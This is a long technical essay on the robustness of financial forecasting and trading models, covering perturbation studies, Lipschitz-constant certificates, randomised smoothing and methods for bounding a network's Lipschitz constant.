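Cumulative volumes should handle small price changes better because the list changes less when an order moves a shorter distance. If a 50-share order moves by one tick or ten, two entries of the plain list change by 50 each, for an l1 distance of 100. In the cumulative list, the distance is 50 for one tick and 500 for ten. The disadvantage is that adding one share changes every cumulative entry from its price onward, up to 20 in all.

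### From forecasts to trades

A perturbation that worsens a forecast may leave the resulting trade unchanged, or even improve it. *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems* (Deza, Travers and colleagues, 2021), another early study, tested a complete trading process on eight randomly chosen S&P 500 stocks. Each day, the forecasting network DeepAR, which Yoon and colleagues also tested, predicted a distribution for the stock's return between the market's open and close. Its inputs included 13 features from Twitter posts, mostly sentiment scores. The trading rule was to buy the stock at the open and sell it at the close if the forecast exceeded a threshold.

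The researchers used gradients to find changes in the Twitter features, within each feature's historical range, that would raise or lower the mean, spread or tail thickness of the forecast. Raising the forecast mean for Autodesk increased the root-mean-square error by 20%, but the strategy's return on the test data improved from −11.3% to −8.5%. For BorgWarner, the error rose by only 10%, but the return fell from 4.3% to −4.6%.

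The threshold explains much of this difference. If the threshold is zero, a forecast that falls from 4% to 2% still leads to a purchase. If the forecast crosses the threshold, the change helps whenever it prevents a losing trade. For Charter Communications, raising the forecast mean increased the share of days with a trade from 40.0% to 74.7%, while the mean return per trade fell from 0.32% to 0.17%. Averaged over all trading days, including those without a trade, the return was about 0.13% in both cases, so the extra trades added almost nothing.

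These results are weak evidence about good forecasting models because the original models had little skill. The Autodesk strategy returned 6,148% on its training data but lost money on later data. A perturbation can easily improve forecasts this weak by chance. Deza and colleagues are still right that a robustness test should include the trading rule, whose output jumps at the threshold.

Averages can hide changed predictions in newer systems too. *FinForesight* (2026) tested two language models from 2025, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two research systems that gather evidence before making a financial forecast. Rewording a question without changing its meaning materially changed 17–24% of predictions. Small numerical changes, such as changes to units or decimal precision, materially changed 7–9%. The mean change in score was below 0.0026 in every case, but this average keeps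 the sign of each change, so improvements and losses cancel, and the effects on individual forecasts could still be large.

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey, describes an early experiment from 2022 on convolutional and LSTM forecasters trained on stock data from 2006 to 2018. Their accuracy fell sharply as the perturbations grew.

For very small perturbations, theory predicts how fast the average loss can grow. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) studies networks that choose trades to offset financial risk. Let V(δ) be the worst average loss when the distribution of market data can shift by at most δ. For small δ,

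V(δ) ≈ V(0) + δ · (E[‖∇ℓ‖^q])^(1/q),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, measured in the dual norm, and q depends on how we measure the shift. The multiplier is a kind of average gradient norm, whereas the Lipschitz constant depends on the largest. Suppose the gradient norm is 1 on 99 market paths and 50 on one. With q = 2, the multiplier is 5.1, but a Lipschitz bound would have to be at least 50. The average is more useful for expected losses over many trades, and the Lipschitz bound for a limit on the loss from any single trade.

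### Training with heavy-tailed noise

A common way to make a model less sensitive is to train it on noisy copies of its inputs while keeping the labels unchanged. For a linear score wᵀx with squared error and independent noise δ of variance σ² in each feature, the expected error is

E[(y − wᵀ(x + δ))²] = (y − wᵀx)² + σ²‖w‖².

The cross term disappears because the noise has mean zero. The noise therefore acts as a penalty on the squared l2 length of w. Since w is the score's gradient, its l2 length is the score's Lipschitz constant. The penalty becomes infinite if the noise has infinite variance, so very heavy-tailed noise needs different treatment.

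Abolghasemi, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *StochLOB*, used heavy-tailed noise because order flow is heavy-tailed. They collected Coinbase order books for five cryptocurrencies, sampled every ten seconds from 18 June to 13 July 2026. Their main features measure how much buying and selling interest appears or disappears at each level of the book.

The largest values of these features had an estimated tail index of 1.62. The share of values above x therefore falls roughly as x^(−1.62), so doubling x makes such values about three times rarer. In a normal distribution, values beyond six standard deviations are over a million times rarer than values beyond three. An index below 2 also implies infinite variance, so the variance formula gᵀΣg would not apply to measurement errors with such heavy tails.

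StochLOB's classifier makes its predictions from clean data. During training, the same network layers also process a noisy copy of the data, and an extra output learns to estimate the direction back towards likelier inputs. This task changes the shared layers, but the finished model doesn't use the noise. One version trains with mostly ordinary noise and occasional large jumps. Another uses α-stable noise, which has heavy tails throughout, with the most extreme scales cut off. The comparison model uses the same network with normally distributed noise.

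Results on ordinary Bitcoin test data were mixed. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over the classes "up", "down" and "stationary". For predictions 100 seconds ahead, the version with jumps scored 0.687 and the best competing model 0.681. At 200 seconds, the α-stable version scored 0.628 and a linear model 0.623. At 1,000 seconds, the linear model was best, with 0.569.

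The gains were larger in turbulent periods. Abolghasemi and colleagues selected the most turbulent tenth of the test windows in three ways. The table gives the F1 score of the better heavy-tailed version minus that of the model with normal noise.

| Windows with the highest | 100 s | 200 s | 500 s | 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change relative to typical changes | +0.008 | −0.007 | +0.019 | +0.043 |
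| Variance of changes | +0.031 | +0.006 | +0.055 | +0.046 |
| Largest change, given the variance | +0.017 | −0.008 | +0.036 | +0.070 |

Heavy-tailed noise did better than normal noise in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and better than the best ordinary classifier, trained without noise, in 9 of 12. However, heavy-tailed noise had an advantage over normal noise because each comparison used the better of two heavy-tailed versions, while normal noise had only one version. The test period also lasted less than four days. That is about 320 non-overlapping periods of 1,000 seconds, so the most turbulent tenth contains only about 32.

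The turbulent inputs were real, unperturbed market data. Better predictions on them suggest that the model works in unusual markets, but they don't show that its output changes less when a price or timestamp is slightly wrong. The training noise was equally strong in every direction, while Abolghasemi and colleagues note that real shocks affect several levels together and have a sign.

In a separate trading test on Chinese stocks, forecast scores again did not match trading results. The version with jumps earned 38.8% in one year. The α-stable version did better than the jump version in 8 of the 12 turbulent comparisons, but it is missing from the table of active strategies, which leaves out models that mostly predicted no change and hardly traded.

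### Lipschitz constants of financial models

No published study appears to constrain a trading model's Lipschitz constant, report its value and also test the model on perturbed market data. In theoretical work, *Detecting data-driven robust statistical arbitrage strategies with deep neural networks* (2022) assumes that trading strategies are Lipschitz but allows an arbitrarily large constant to avoid excluding too many strategies. *Deep Empirical Risk Minimization in finance* (2020) remarks that the constant is large in financial applications and hard to restrict in deep networks.

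In *RegimeNAS*, Devadiga and Shailesh (2025) trained a model to forecast daily cryptocurrency prices, penalising large Lipschitz constants and limiting how much each layer could stretch its input. Removing these measures raised the mean absolute error by 12.4%. But the same experiment also removed gradient clipping, which limits the size of training updates, so it is unclear which change caused the increase. The paper reports no Lipschitz constant and no perturbation test. Its stability theorem holds the market data fixed and covers only changes in the model's estimated probabilities of different market conditions, so it gives no guarantee against errors in prices.

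The closest study to a measured bound is Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*. They trained two small versions of Mamba, a network that keeps a running memory of a data stream, on one day of order-book data. Each number h in this memory follows the rule

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − aₜ)cₜ,

where the input determines both the target cₜ and the weight aₜ. The weight equals e^(−λΔₜ), where λ is a fixed decay rate and Δₜ is a timescale that the model computes at each step.

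Suppose an original and a perturbed stream start with the same memory, and no target exceeds M in absolute value. At every step, their targets differ by at most η and their timescales by at most a factor e^ρ. Humphries and Midgley prove that the two memories never differ by more than

E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1).

The proof shows that the new gap is at most aₜ times the old gap plus (1 − aₜ) times E. This is a weighted average of the old gap and E, so a gap that starts at zero never exceeds E, however long the stream. The proof relies on the fact that changing the timescale by a factor of at most e^ρ changes the weight aₜ by at most (e^ρ − 1)(1 − aₜ). When a small timescale makes the memory decay slowly, the error added at each step is also small.

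With M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.21. Humphries and Midgley also construct streams whose gap comes arbitrarily close to 0.10, so no bound based only on these three quantities could be lower than 0.10.

The bounds for whole blocks of the trained networks are far looser, at more than 100,000 times the largest changes that gradient attacks found. Part of the gap may exist because the attacks missed worse perturbations. Some of it probably also comes from how the ranges for each layer are calculated, since the calculation must cover every possible input and can combine extreme values that never occur together.

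## What does a bounded Lipschitz constant guarantee?

A bound on the Lipschitz constant limits the effect of every perturbation up to a given size, so it can rule out small changes in market data that alter a prediction. Perturbation tests can find such changes but cannot rule them out.

### Numerical outputs

If a model has Lipschitz constant L, an input perturbation of size ε changes its output by at most Lε. For example, the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ has a Lipschitz constant of 5 in the l2 norm. The perturbation (−0.02, −0.01) has size about 0.022, so it can change the score by at most about 0.11, and the actual change is 0.10. Tan and Wu (2023) rely on this property in *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks*, for networks that predict the state of a chemical reactor.

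For random noise δ, squaring the inequality and averaging gives

E[(f(x + δ) − f(x))²] ≤ L² · E[‖δ‖²].

The errors can be correlated and need not average to zero, but their mean squared size must be finite. If it is infinite, as with very heavy-tailed errors, the mean absolute change in the output is still at most L times the mean size of the errors, provided that mean is finite.

The bound can be far larger than the actual change in a particular model's output. For bid-ask bounce in the window of 60 one-second returns, the root-mean-square change is 1.4 bp for the plain sum and 15.4 bp for the alternating sum, while the bound is 85 bp for both. But no smaller bound holds for every model with the same constant, because f(x) = L‖x‖ reaches the bound at zero, where every perturbation of size r changes the output by exactly Lr.

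### Class predictions

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let A be the predicted class and m the margin, the gap between the top two scores. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that if the scores together have constant L in the l2 norm, no perturbation smaller than

m / (√2 · L)

can change the predicted class.

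To prove this, let a be the change in the score of A and b the change in the score of some other class. The Lipschitz inequality limits the combined change in all the scores, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². The gap between the two scores changes by a − b, and

(a − b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a + b)² ≤ 2L²‖δ‖².

The gap therefore changes by at most √2 · L‖δ‖. The worst case is when A's score falls and a rival's score rises by the same amount. The gap was at least m, so it stays positive if ‖δ‖ is below m / (√2 · L). This holds for every rival class, so A keeps the highest score.

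The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both by 10 and leaves the radius unchanged, so a large margin is not evidence of robustness unless the constant is known. Brau and colleagues plotted the margins of two networks for inputs near a small photograph. The margin of an ordinary network fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

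The factor √2 is specific to the l2 norm. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, give the general formula for the radius, which is m/L for the l1 norm and m/(2L) for the l-infinity norm. The constant must use the same norm for inputs and scores. The argument also works for distances that do not come from a norm. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes text classifiers whose scores change by a bounded amount for each character inserted, deleted or replaced, so their certified radius is a number of edits. A similar distance might suit order-book lists, where one new order can shift every later level.

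Bounding the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores often gives a larger radius than bounding the constant of all the scores together. Suppose the scores for "buy" and "sell" are 10x₁ + x₂ and 10x₁ − x₂. Their difference is 2x₂, which has a constant of 2, so the class cannot change unless the perturbation reaches m/2. The two scores together have a constant of 14.1, mostly because of the shared term 10x₁, and the formula above gives a radius of only m/20.

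### Local constants

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a version that uses local constants of score differences. Let K(R) be an upper bound on these constants within distance R of the input. The certified radius is then at least

min(R, m / K(R)).

The limit R is necessary because K(R) does not bound how fast the scores change outside the ball. Suppose R is 0.5 and the margin is 1, and the margin can fall at a rate of at most 1 within the ball but at a rate of 20 beyond it. Dividing the margin by the local constant gives 1.0, but the margin could fall to 0.5 at the edge of the ball and reach zero at a distance of 0.525. The certified radius is therefore limited to 0.5. A larger R raises this limit but may also raise K(R), so several values are worth trying.

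Hein and Andriushchenko argue that a good classifier should be nearly constant over large regions and change steeply between them. The steep parts determine the global constant, which also applies to inputs far from any boundary. In their experiments, local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones. Their proof requires differentiable scores, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extends the result to networks with kinks, such as those using ReLU.

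Replacing a global Lipschitz constant with a local one doesn't always improve the guarantee much. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared certified radii with the smallest harmful perturbations that an attack could find. For a small image classifier with ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012 and the median harmful perturbation was 0.97. They estimated that the calculated bound was 39.9 times the true global constant, and that the true global constant was only 1.13 times the local one. Most of the gap therefore came from overestimating the global constant.

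### A worked example with market data

Suppose a classifier has L = 1 in the l2 norm, and its inputs are returns divided by their usual standard deviation. Its scores are 1.2 for "up", 0.7 for "unchanged" and 0.1 for "down". The margin is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5/√2 = 0.354 standard deviations.

If the latest trade is at the ask instead of the bid, the latest return rises by the full spread of 2 bp. The effect on the standardised feature depends on the return interval.

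| Feature | Standard deviation | Shift from one trade | Within radius of 0.354? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-second return | 1.64 bp | 1.22 | No |
| Five-minute return | 14.3 bp | 0.14 | Yes |

The certificate cannot rule out a class change for the one-second return, because that would require a margin of at least 1.73. This shift cannot change the class for the five-minute return.

The shift increases when a trade affects more than one feature. A trade in the middle of a window ends one return and starts the next, so both change by 2 bp in opposite directions. For five-minute returns, the combined shift is 0.20, which is still within the radius. If every trade in the window can be on either side, n five-minute returns can be off by 0.14√n in total. The certificate covers this error for up to six returns.

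Timing errors are usually smaller. A price that is 20 ms old is typically off by 0.12 bp, which shifts a one-second return by 0.07 standard deviations. The radius is about five times that shift, so it covers most timing errors in ordinary conditions, but not necessarily in a burst of trading.

We compute the certified radius around the input that the model received, so we don't need to know the true input. If the measurement error is smaller than this radius, the model would have assigned the true input the same class.

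### Constants along a pipeline

If a feature map φ has constant L_φ and a model f has constant L_f, then

‖f(φ(x)) − f(φ(y))‖ ≤ L_f · ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L_f · L_φ · ‖x − y‖.

The Lipschitz constant of the whole pipeline is at most the product of the feature map's constant and the model's constant, provided both are computed with the same norm on the features. This product may be larger than the pipeline's actual constant, because the model may respond only weakly in the direction that the feature map stretches most.

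Halving the feature map's constant improves the guarantee as much as halving the model's. A standardised one-second return is the difference of two log prices divided by 1.64 bp. If both prices can be wrong, the return's constant is √2/1.64 = 0.86 per basis point. The radius of 0.354 then corresponds to an l2 error of 0.41 bp in the two prices, which is less than the 1 bp that bounce adds to each. For a five-minute return with the same model, the constant is 0.099 and the tolerated error is 3.6 bp.

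Some feature maps greatly reduce the input error that the guarantee covers. Suppose the feature is a return divided by recent volatility, with a minimum volatility of 0.1 bp. In a quiet market at that minimum, a 1 bp error in the return changes the feature by 10. The guarantee then covers an error of only 0.035 bp in the return, even if the volatility estimate is exact.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give rules for other combinations. The constant of a sum is at most L₁ + L₂, and that of two outputs placed side by side is at most √(L₁² + L₂²). The second rule matters when many features use the same price. If ten features each change by 0.1 per basis point of the latest price, the vector of all ten changes by 0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.32 per basis point.

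A feature map with jumps, such as hard time bins, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so no bound on the model can give a guarantee about the raw timestamps. With linear interpolation between bins, the guarantee covers the whole pipeline. Suppose a model of traded volume has a constant of 0.001 per share in the l1 norm and a margin of 0.1. Its predicted class cannot change if the features move by less than 100 shares. Shifting a 200-share trade by 0.2 ms can move hard 100 ms bins by 400 shares, but interpolated bins by at most 0.8 shares.

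Constants also multiply when a model forecasts several steps ahead by using its own output as the next input. An initial error never grows if the constant is 1, but it can grow by a factor of 6.7 in 20 steps if the constant is 1.1.

### Why researchers target the constant

The Lipschitz constant appeals to researchers partly because it does not depend on known attacks. Designers of earlier defences often showed that existing attacks failed, but others then found stronger ones. Tsuzuku and colleagues mention that many defences in papers accepted at a major 2018 conference failed soon after acceptance. A valid Lipschitz bound limits how much the output can change under any perturbation of a given size, including those nobody has searched for. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that such guarantees also cover noise and sensor failure.

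The certificate also takes little computation. Engineers calculate a global Lipschitz constant once, after training. Certifying each prediction then takes one forward pass (an ordinary evaluation of the network), a subtraction and a division. This is useful in trading, where a model may have to act within milliseconds.

Engineers can also bound a deep network's Lipschitz constant one layer at a time, because the network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the network, however many layers it has.

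The table compares this approach with three others.

| Method | Guarantee | Extra work per certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | No certificate |
| Formal verification | Holds with certainty if the check succeeds | Solver or bound calculation |
| Randomised smoothing | Holds with high probability | Many noisy evaluations |
| Known Lipschitz constant | Holds with certainty | Almost none |

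Adversarial training searches for harmful perturbations and teaches the model to classify the perturbed inputs correctly. It can make a model much more robust, but the search may miss the worst perturbation. Brau and colleagues note that the training therefore minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. They also distinguish robustness from certifiability. A network may resist all small perturbations even if there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, but its prediction may be guaranteed only within a tiny radius of each input.

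Formal verification checks a finished network. Solvers such as Marabou perform exact verification, which is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the time required can grow extremely fast with network size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the outputs of individual neurons). Conservative methods are faster because they calculate a range that must contain each neuron's output, but if the ranges are too wide, they can fail to certify a robust prediction.

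Verification has an advantage for market data because it lets us set a separate error limit for each feature. A Lipschitz certificate covers a ball, so it allows the same error in a five-minute return as in a one-second return unless we rescale them. Verification may be the better choice for a small trading model that doesn't have to certify each signal immediately.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from any existing one, called the base classifier. For each input, the smoothed classifier repeatedly adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every feature and predicts the base classifier's most frequent class. The base classifier can be a large network or a tree ensemble, and its scores don't need a finite Lipschitz constant.

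Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier chooses the most likely class under this noise, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed class cannot change within an l2 radius of

(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.84 into about 1 and 0.977 into about 2. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.10, the radius is 0.32. They also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these two probabilities alone.

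*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same radius from the Lipschitz constant of Φ⁻¹(p(x)), which is at most 1/σ. Here p(x) is the probability of a given class under noise around x.

To see why, suppose the base classifier is a step function that outputs "buy" when a single feature x is above zero. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the probability of "buy" is Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Applying the probit function gives x/σ, a straight line whose slope, 1/σ, is its Lipschitz constant. The original step function has no finite Lipschitz constant because it jumps at zero.

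The general proof shows that no base classifier can produce a steeper slope:

1. Write the noise as σZ, where Z is standard normal noise. Let c be 1 where the base classifier chooses the class and 0 elsewhere. In a direction u of length 1, the slope of p is E[c(x + σZ) · (Z·u)] / σ, where Z·u is the component of the noise along u.
2. For a given p, this average is largest if the base classifier chooses the class exactly for the share p of the noise that points furthest along u. The slope is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / σ, where φ is the standard normal density.
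3. The slope of the probit function at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). By the chain rule, we multiply the two slopes, and φ cancels to leave 1/σ.

A perturbation of size r can therefore lower the top class's probit value by at most r/σ and raise the runner-up's by at most r/σ. The gap between them shrinks by at most 2r/σ, which gives the radius above.

For most networks, we can't calculate these probabilities exactly, so we estimate them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence limit for p_A. They used one minus this limit as an upper limit for p_B, and issued no certificate if the lower limit was one half or less. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying a small image took 15 seconds on a graphics processor of the time, and certifying a full-sized ImageNet photograph took 110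 seconds.

Larger radii need many more samples. Even if all the noisy copies receive the same class, 100 samples can certify a radius of only 1.5σ at this confidence level, and 100,000 samples only 3.8σ. Increasing σ also enlarges the radius, but it lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a σ of 0.25 gave a certified robust accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. A σ of 1.0 gave 12% at a radius of 3.0 and an ordinary accuracy of 44%. Adversarial training provides no certificate itself, but it can improve one. Salman and colleagues raised the 49% to 56% by training the base classifier on perturbations that fooled the smoothed one.

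The norm also matters. Zhang and colleagues cite results showing that the l-infinity radius that smoothing can usefully certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of features. Smoothing is therefore poorly suited to cases where many features can each have a sizeable error.

To cover the shift of 1.22 standard deviations in the one-second return with σ = 1, the trading classifier's base model would have to choose the same class for at least 89% of noisy inputs. Few short-term forecasts are likely to stay that consistent when the added noise is as large as the usual variation of each feature. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of sampling error, which a valid Lipschitz bound doesn't have. A model that issues a signal every second produces 23,400 certificates per trading day, so as many as 23 could be wrong on average.

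## How is a network's Lipschitz constant computed or bounded?

The certificates in the previous section require a network's Lipschitz constant, or at least an upper bound on it. For most networks, no known method can compute the exact constant in a reasonable time, so engineers use bounds and estimates.

Underestimating the Lipschitz constant can make a robustness certificate invalid, whereas overestimating it only makes the certified radius smaller than necessary. Suppose a trading classifier has a margin of 0.5 and a true constant of 1, so its certified radius is 0.354. An upper bound of 2 on the constant reduces the radius to 0.177, which is still valid. An estimate of 0.8 gives a radius of 0.442, and a perturbation of size 0.4 might then change the predicted class despite being within that radius.

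Perturbation tests and the gradient norm at any single input give only lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. These bounds are still useful for checking upper bounds, because the true constant lies between the two.

### Why exact computation is intractable

A ReLU neuron has slope 1 when its input is positive and slope 0 when its input is negative. In each region of the input space where the same neurons are active, the network is linear and its Jacobian is constant. We could therefore find the Lipschitz constant by computing the Jacobian norm in every region and taking the largest. But a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons can have 1,276 regions with two input features and about 13 billion with ten.

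Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the l2 constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. A fast algorithm for all such networks would also solve many problems that have no known fast algorithm. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extended the result to the l1, l-infinity and related norms. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the constant to within a fixed factor is NP-hard. They also showed that, under a standard assumption about computation, no general method can be much faster than visiting all the pieces.

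*APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that computing the Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard even when the network has only one input. The proof starts from the known hard problem of finding how many conditions in a list, such as "A or not B", can be true at once. It constructs a network that divides its input range into intervals, one for each way of making the variables true or false. The network's slope on each interval is proportional to the number of conditions that hold there, so the Lipschitz constant gives the answer to the original problem. That problem is hard to solve even to within about 5%, so computing the constant to that accuracy is hard too.

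These results concern the hardest networks of a given size, and others can be easier. Jordan and Dimakis compute exact local constants with integer programming, but their method only handles networks with tens of neurons.

### The product bound

A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a bias and applies an activation function to each entry of the result. The bias doesn't affect the Lipschitz constant because it cancels when we subtract two outputs. In the l2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of the matrix multiplication is the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The product bound is the product of all the layers' spectral norms and the Lipschitz constants of their activation functions.

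The Lipschitz constant of ReLU is 1. Luo and colleagues correct the constants of the sigmoid and softmax functions to 1/4 and 1/2, respectively. Earlier papers had used 1 for both. In a network with three sigmoid layers, the sigmoid correction makes the product bound 64 times smaller.

A network with two neurons shows why the product bound can be too large. It computes the absolute value:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

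The first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, 1). Both have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2, but the true constant is 1. The bound is too large because it allows for both neurons being active and changing the output in the same direction, when at most one is active at any input. The error compounds with depth. Ten copies of this network in a row still compute |x|, so the true constant is still 1, but the product bound is 1,024.

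The bound also depends on how we scale the weights in each layer. If we multiply the first neuron's incoming weight by 100 and divide its outgoing weight by 100, the network computes the same function. But the spectral norms become 100.005 and 1.00005, and the product bound rises from 2 to about 100.

### Computing the spectral norm from below and above

Power iteration is the usual way to compute the spectral norm of a matrix W. It starts with a random vector u of length 1 and repeatedly multiplies it by WᵀW, rescaling it to length 1 each time. This turns u towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of Wu is the current estimate. The estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, because W cannot stretch any vector by a factor larger than its spectral norm.

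Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm of a weight matrix W from above. It starts with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. This equals the square root of σ₁² + σ₂² + …, where the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are the amounts by which W stretches certain perpendicular directions. The largest, σ₁, is the spectral norm, so the Frobenius norm can't be smaller. Replacing W with WᵀW squares every singular value, which makes the largest one account for more of the sum. After k replacements, the method takes the 2ᵏ-th root of the resulting matrix's Frobenius norm to undo the squaring.

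Suppose W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its singular values are 3 and 1, and power iteration starts from (1, 0).

| Estimate | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| Second | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| Third | 2.9998 | 3.00006 |

If power iteration starts from a vector in the direction (1, −1) instead, it returns 1 every time, because W does not change that vector's direction. A random start almost never has exactly that direction, but *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) notes that convergence can be slow for some matrices and starting vectors. Small errors also multiply across layers, so if power iteration stops 1% too low in each of ten layers, the product of the estimates is almost 10% too low and may not be an upper bound.

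*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) proves that every Gram estimate is an upper bound and that convergence is quadratic, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step. Repeated squaring soon produces numbers too large for a computer to represent, so the software rescales the matrix at each step and must undo the scaling at the end. Otherwise, the result may no longer be an upper bound. Each step multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector, which takes more arithmetic but runs efficiently on graphics processors.

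Convolutional layers apply one small set of weights, the kernel, at every position in an image or time series. The matrix for the whole layer can be very large, so engineers prefer to bound its spectral norm using the kernel. One earlier bound rearranges the kernel into four matrices and multiplies the smallest of their spectral norms by the square root of the number of positions in the kernel. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) obtains a tighter bound by treating the kernel as a single multidimensional array.

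### Semidefinite programming

The product bound is computed from each layer separately. Semidefinite programming can use the fact that when a ReLU neuron's input changes, its output never moves in the opposite direction or by a larger amount. This is enough to prove that the absolute-value network has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Let Δ be a change in x, and let a and b be the resulting changes in the outputs of the two neurons. Then a lies between 0 and Δ, and b lies between 0 and −Δ, which we can write as

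a² ≤ aΔ and b² ≤ −bΔ.

Multiplying both inequalities by 2 and adding them gives 2a² + 2b² ≤ 2(a − b)Δ. The left side equals (a + b)² + (a − b)², so

(a + b)² ≤ 2(a − b)Δ − (a − b)² = Δ² − (Δ − a + b)² ≤ Δ².

The output changes by a + b, so it never changes by more than the input.

For larger networks, a computer program searches for such proofs. The slope of each activation function has a lower and an upper limit (0 and 1 for ReLU), and these limits give one quadratic inequality per neuron. The program multiplies each inequality by a non-negative number, adds the results, and searches for the multipliers that prove the smallest Lipschitz bound. A proof is valid if a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and semidefinite programming is a standard method for optimising under such a condition. LipSDP, a well-known version from 2019, puts the whole network into one large matrix.

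These bounds can still be loose because they ignore biases. For example, the function ReLU(x + b₁) − ReLU(x + b₂) has a Lipschitz constant of 0 if the biases are equal, because the two terms cancel. If b₁ = 1 and b₂ = −1, the constant is 1, because the slope is 1 between x = −1 and x = 1. A method that ignores biases must give the same bound in both cases, so that bound must be at least 1.

### Splitting the problem by layer

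LipSDP becomes very slow as networks get deeper. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, split its large matrix condition into a sequence of small ones, one per layer. After each layer, their method passes on a matrix M for which

ΔzᵀMΔz ≤ ‖Δx‖²,

where Δx is the change in the network's input and Δz is the change in the layer's output. This matrix describes how far the layer's outputs can move together in every direction, while the product bound carries forward only a single number. The split itself loses nothing, but the method chooses the multipliers one layer at a time, so it may miss a better combination.

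The method also computes local bounds by narrowing the slope limits. Suppose a neuron uses the tanh activation function, whose slope is between 0 and 1. Its input is 2 at the centre of the input region, and the method has already bounded the Lipschitz constant of this value by 3. Within a radius of 0.1, the neuron's input must stay between 1.7 and 2.3, where the slope of tanh is between 0.04 and 0.125. These narrower limits tighten the bounds for the next layer, and so on through the network. Biases now affect the bounds because they help determine each neuron's input range.

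The most accurate of the three versions uses a separate multiplier for each neuron, and a faster one uses a single multiplier per layer. The third replaces the search with a formula and takes almost no time. For the absolute-value network, this formula gives a global bound of √2, which is between the product bound of 2 and the true Lipschitz constant of 1.

Xu and Sivaranjani tested the method on randomly generated networks with 30 to 70 layers and up to 120 neurons per layer. Standard LipSDP exceeded the one-hour time limit, so they ran it on blocks of ten layers and multiplied the blocks' bounds. Even with three processor cores, split LipSDP was only slightly faster in some tests than the most accurate version of the new method was with one core, and it was generally slower in others. The new method's computing time grew in proportion to depth.

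In one test on a 40-layer network, the most accurate version gave a bound more than 10 million times smaller than split LipSDP's. Much of the difference arose because the new bound covered only inputs within a distance of 1 from a chosen point, where the network was nearly flat, while LipSDP's covered all inputs.

Another test used a 30-layer network with a product bound of 3.07 × 10¹⁰ and a gradient norm of 0.0015 at the chosen input. As the region around that input shrank, the bounds from the two more accurate versions approached the gradient norm. Since the gradient norm is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, these bounds were almost exact for small regions.

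The gain was smaller on a trained network. For a classifier of handwritten digits with a product bound of 236, the local bounds made the average certified radius 6.14 times larger. Unlike a global bound, a local bound needs a new calculation for every input, so a trading model that issues a signal each second could use only the faster versions.

### Bounding the Jacobian

Another approach computes limits on the Jacobian within a region. The Jacobian of a ReLU network is a product of its weight matrices, with a diagonal matrix of neuron slopes between each pair:

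J = Wₙ Dₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ … D₁ W₁.

The method first bounds each neuron's input over the region. The neuron's slope is 1 if this range is entirely positive and 0 if it is entirely negative. If the range contains zero, the neuron is unstable and its slope could be anything from 0 to 1.

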